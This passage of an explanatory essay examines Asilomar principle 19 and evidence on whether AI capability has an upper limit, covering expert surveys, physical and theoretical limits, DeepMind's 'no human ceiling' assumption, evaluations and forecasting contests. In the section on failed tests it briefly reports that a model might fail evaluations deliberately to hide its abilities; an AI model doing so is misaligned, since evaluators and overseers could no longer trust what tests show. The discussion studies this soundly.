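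The text does not support Weld's reading, since Principle 19 gives no date and appears under the heading "Longer-term Issues". But people seldom warn against an assumption unless they think it matters now, so he could be right about how readers would interpret it. Whether his fear of distraction is justified depends on the work. Research on supervising AI systems can help with both present and future ones, as the White House argued, whereas a basic income would do nothing to prevent reward hacking. Where the projects differ, they may compete for the same money and attention.

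The objection had more force by 2026, when fear of AI was far more common. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and argued that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one. He did not mind people discussing it as science fiction, but he thought it "very, very harmful" as the dominant discourse. Both men object to how much attention distant risks get, which principle 19 does not address.

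The AI100 panel similarly feared that a suspicious public would slow AI down or drive it underground, and so hinder safety work. Russell answers that accidents hold back a technology more than warnings do. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, several countries gave up nuclear power or planned to. From 1991 to 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before the accident. If Russell is right that Chernobyl caused most of this decline, people who want AI's benefits have a reason to fund safety research.

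Patrick Lin's warning about tiny probabilities of vast harm, which he made about principle 21, is an objection to premise 4. He also pointed out that "commensurate", the principle's word for the right amount of effort, is ambiguous. Planners could match their effort to a harm's probability, its size or the product of the two, and each choice would lead to different conclusions.

Lin's warning is a good reason to distrust arguments that rely on odds as low as his one in a hundred million, but the case for early preparation can use much higher odds. In the timing example, starting now instead of in 20 years lowers the chance of being too late by 40 percentage points. If being too late led to catastrophe one time in twenty, an early start would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Few governments would ignore a risk of that size, and the calculation does not depend on counting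 trillions of future people.

But nobody knows whether one in twenty is reasonable. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and called the estimate highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. If his figures are roughly right, Lin's warning does not apply. But they are one philosopher's judgement, and someone who thinks the odds are millions of times lower can still raise Lin's objection.

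### Who cites the principle

The main dispute that mentioned principle 19 by name took place on the Future of Life Institute's website. In January 2017 the institute published Weld's objection below the principle, followed by Roman Yampolskiy's advice to prepare for maximally capable AI. A month later Conn added the views of other researchers she had interviewed.

Elsewhere, people usually make the argument without mentioning the principle. Russell signed the Asilomar list, but he does not cite principle 19 in his 2019 reply to Ng and the AI100 panel, although he argues against the assumption the principle warns about. Max Tegmark made the same appeal to the lack of consensus a few months before Asilomar. In gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a news story about the 2016 AI100 report, he calls the panel's claim about superhuman robots "controversial" and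 says that some AI researchers find it too pessimistic.

Writers may leave the principle out because they have stronger support for premise 1. Carlsmith argues that the human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, constraints that machines do not share. If he is right, human ability is not the upper limit, whether or not experts agree.

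## Evidence on whether AI capability has a limit

The advice in principle 19 is based on the claim that people do not agree about how capable AI can become. Surveys could test this claim, but the best-known ones measure something else.

### What the surveys asked

In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date moved to 2116 when the researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Both questions are about timing, but the answers have some bearing on limits, because the average could not have reached 50% if most of the researchers had been sure that AI would stall below human level.

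The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 people for a 2025 panel report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't show whether new approaches could produce it.

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a more recent survey, again about dates, which asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to describing their answers as "bullish".

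Even near-agreement among forecasters can mean little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters there put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95%, but the question defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

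Sceptics' writing is more informative about limits than any of these polls. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most talk of superintelligence, yet they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to "increase indefinitely". They disagree with people who fear superintelligence partly about how far AI can surpass human performance. They think trained people already do many tasks nearly as well as anyone or anything could, so a machine could keep improving and still not do much better than people at those tasks.

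### Limits in physics and theory

Physics limits what a machine can do, but the limit is far above human ability. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer made from one kilogram of matter. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can move from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd assumed the computer could use all the energy in its mass, which is about 9 × 10^16 joules for a kilogram. That gives a maximum of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

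Carlsmith, the philosopher who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI, concluded in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain. Lloyd's limit is 5 × 10^35 times higher. Nobody could build Lloyd's computer, which would have to harness as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases. But even if matching the brain took a million times more operations per second than Carlsmith estimated, and engineers reached only a trillion-trillionth of Lloyd's limit, their machine would still be about 500,000 times faster than it needed to be to match the brain.

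However, a machine's ability depends on more than the number of operations it can perform. By a classic estimate, there are at least 10^120 possible games of chess. Lloyd's computer would need about 2 × 10^69 seconds to go through them all, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds. Yet a phone can beat the world champion, because a good chess program ignores almost all of those games. The physical limit therefore shows that physics does not stop machines at human level, but it does not show what a machine with so much computing power could do.

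Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, suggests limits on the tasks AI can do. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of n switches, each extra switch doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more switches in the same time.

Many of these limits are conjectures. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that no method can avoid this kind of explosive growth for certain logic puzzles. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists candidate refutations of that hypothesis among the things AI systems produced in 2026. If one is correct, the limit that computer scientists had assumed does not exist. Complexity also restricts people as much as machines, and both get round it by accepting good answers instead of perfect ones. For example, a delivery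 company can use a short route without proving that it is the shortest.

Chaotic systems such as the weather set another kind of limit, because tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is no longer useful. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. No amount of intelligence removes this problem, although a better forecaster may find better data or a quantity that is easier to predict.

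Intelligence in general also has a theoretical limit. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI". Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier developed a mathematical version of this idea. Their ideal agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments count for more. It updates these weights as it observes the world and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

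Legg and Hutter score an agent by adding up its expected reward in each environment, using the same weights for every agent. No agent can score higher than the ideal one, so intelligence in this sense has an upper limit. But the ideal agent needs unlimited computation, so no real machine can equal it. The theory also gives no score for humans, so it cannot be used to measure how far people are from the limit.

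A system far beyond human level would still not be omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues say it might not be able to cure ageing, upload human brains or reshape matter at will with tiny robots.

### Limits in practice

Developers could run short of computing power, data or real-world experience long before they approached any theoretical limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective computing power by multiplying three yearly trends: hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms triple what the same amount of computing can achieve. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion.

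Spending cannot grow at this rate for long, since it would increase more than 9,000-fold in ten years. But even if spending stopped growing, the authors expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

The effect of the extra computing power on ability is harder to predict. If each step in ability took ten times as much computing power as the last, tenfold annual growth would yield only one step a year. Researchers have found regular relationships between computing power and performance, known as scaling laws, but these hold over a limited range and some have broken down. Developers may also run out of good text to train on, although systems can generate new data by acting in simulations or in the world. Genewein and colleagues think that progress could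 continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that current methods may equally reach their "natural" limits by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress the need for real-world experience more than any other obstacle. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and data, but that took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Drug research and economic policy depend on experiments with people, and no society is likely to let AI developers run those as fast as the technology allows.

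All these obstacles could delay AI for a long time, but they would set an upper limit on its capability only if nobody ever found a way around them. Most warnings about data or computing power are therefore claims about how long progress will take.

### Google DeepMind's planning assumption

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make an assumption they call "No human ceiling". They see no "fundamental blockers" that would limit AI to human level under the current paradigm, broadly interpreted, so they treat more powerful systems as "a serious possibility to prepare for". Krakovna, one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, co-wrote the paper.

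They give two brief reasons. First, even if AI only matched current human abilities, developers could run it at far greater scale and speed, and the results might be qualitatively beyond anything people have achieved. Second, AI can work directly with data that people do not understand intuitively. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and can work with them more directly than any human can.

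AlphaFold shows that a machine can far exceed people in one field, but not that it can do so in most. The argument from scale is more general. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and that it is not more intelligent than such people in any useful sense. This reply works only as long as the people add something. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it.

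DeepMind's assumption goes further than principle 19 in that it leads to a specific plan. People will find it hard to supervise systems more capable than they are, so Shah and colleagues want AI to help. Principle 19 is based on disagreement among experts, whereas DeepMind's researchers made their assumption because they looked for a barrier at human level and did not see one. If every expert came to agree with the assumption, the researchers could keep it, but the principle would lose its stated reason.

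Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, so they say their approach need not withstand "arbitrarily capable AI systems". They plan for the next few stages of growth, up to systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

### Why a failed test proves little

When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, its failure at a task should not be treated as evidence of a limit, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may be due either to a lack of ability or to the tester not finding the right way to use the model.

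Their best example comes from computer security. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Treating the 5% score as the model's limit would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

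A model might also fail deliberately, to hide what it can do. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training the model on examples of the task, but they have no examples of attacks that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities with current methods.

Failed attempts are still some evidence of a model's limits. If many skilled teams try hard to get a model to do something and none succeeds, the model probably cannot do it with the tools they had. But a later model may succeed.

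### Forecasting, a claimed limit under test

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that both areas have a lot of "irreducible error", because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the best possible level.

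The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. Most of the error comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better.

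For several months after the prediction, AI was nowhere near testing it. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
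|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The questions change each time, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. The summer gap is far too small to show which team was better, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. The professionals still did better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot.

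AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported in July that AI was probably level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

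Good Judgment disputed the July result in *Not So Fast*, partly because the benchmark compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, which does not fit the 2026 scores. Metaculus found no statistically significant difference in the spring tournament either.

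These results refute the view, once held by Robert de Neufville, that AI could not match good human forecasters. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and a year later he withdrew this in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. By then he was working with an AI forecasting company, but he also gave a reason for changing his mind. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, and then they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

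But the results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. If AI and trained people are both close to the best possible performance, they should nearly tie. The Cup win counts slightly against the prediction, but it was a single contest on a wide variety of events, and it was a win over individual entrants, not a team of trained forecasters.

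A near-tie would also occur if AI were about to overtake people, so the next few tournaments will be more informative than the last two. If the bots' score stays around zero for years while AI improves at other things, the claimed limit will look real. If the score rises to +10, the prediction will have failed.

Another difficulty with "irreducible error" is that how random an event seems depends on what the forecaster knows. An election candidate may seem to have a 50% chance of winning to someone who reads the newspapers, but a 70% chance to someone who has analysed every local poll. AI can read far more than a team of people can, and nobody knows how much useful information people are missing.

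The contests also cover only some kinds of forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to score because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won.

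The prediction about persuasion is even harder to test, because researchers could hardly try to persuade volunteers to do something that would ruin them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one set of experiments people could lose only a small sum, such as a £20 bonus that they gave to charity.

### Mathematics, open-ended work and failed optimism

AI progressed faster in mathematics. In June 2026, the best system solved six or seven of ten research-level problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's AI model, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Genewein and colleagues list other AI work from 2026, including a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers.

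The results show that the limit of AI capability is not below original mathematics. They are weaker evidence that AI can go far beyond people. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the Riemann proof extended to a more general version of the hypothesis, but on the same day someone announced a proof of that version that involved no AI.

Mathematics may also be a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

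Kapoor and colleagues do not present this as a permanent limit. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with better models and tools. That is sensible, since GPT-4 Turbo did much better with improved tools. One plausible explanation for the gap is that developers can train a system on millions of problems if a computer marks the answers, but not if each answer takes an expert a day to judge. If so, better ways of judging open-ended work would narrow the gap.

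People who expected too much of AI have been wrong as well. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Ten years later, an article that AI Forecast Ledger summarises found that AI had changed radiologists' jobs but not replaced them.
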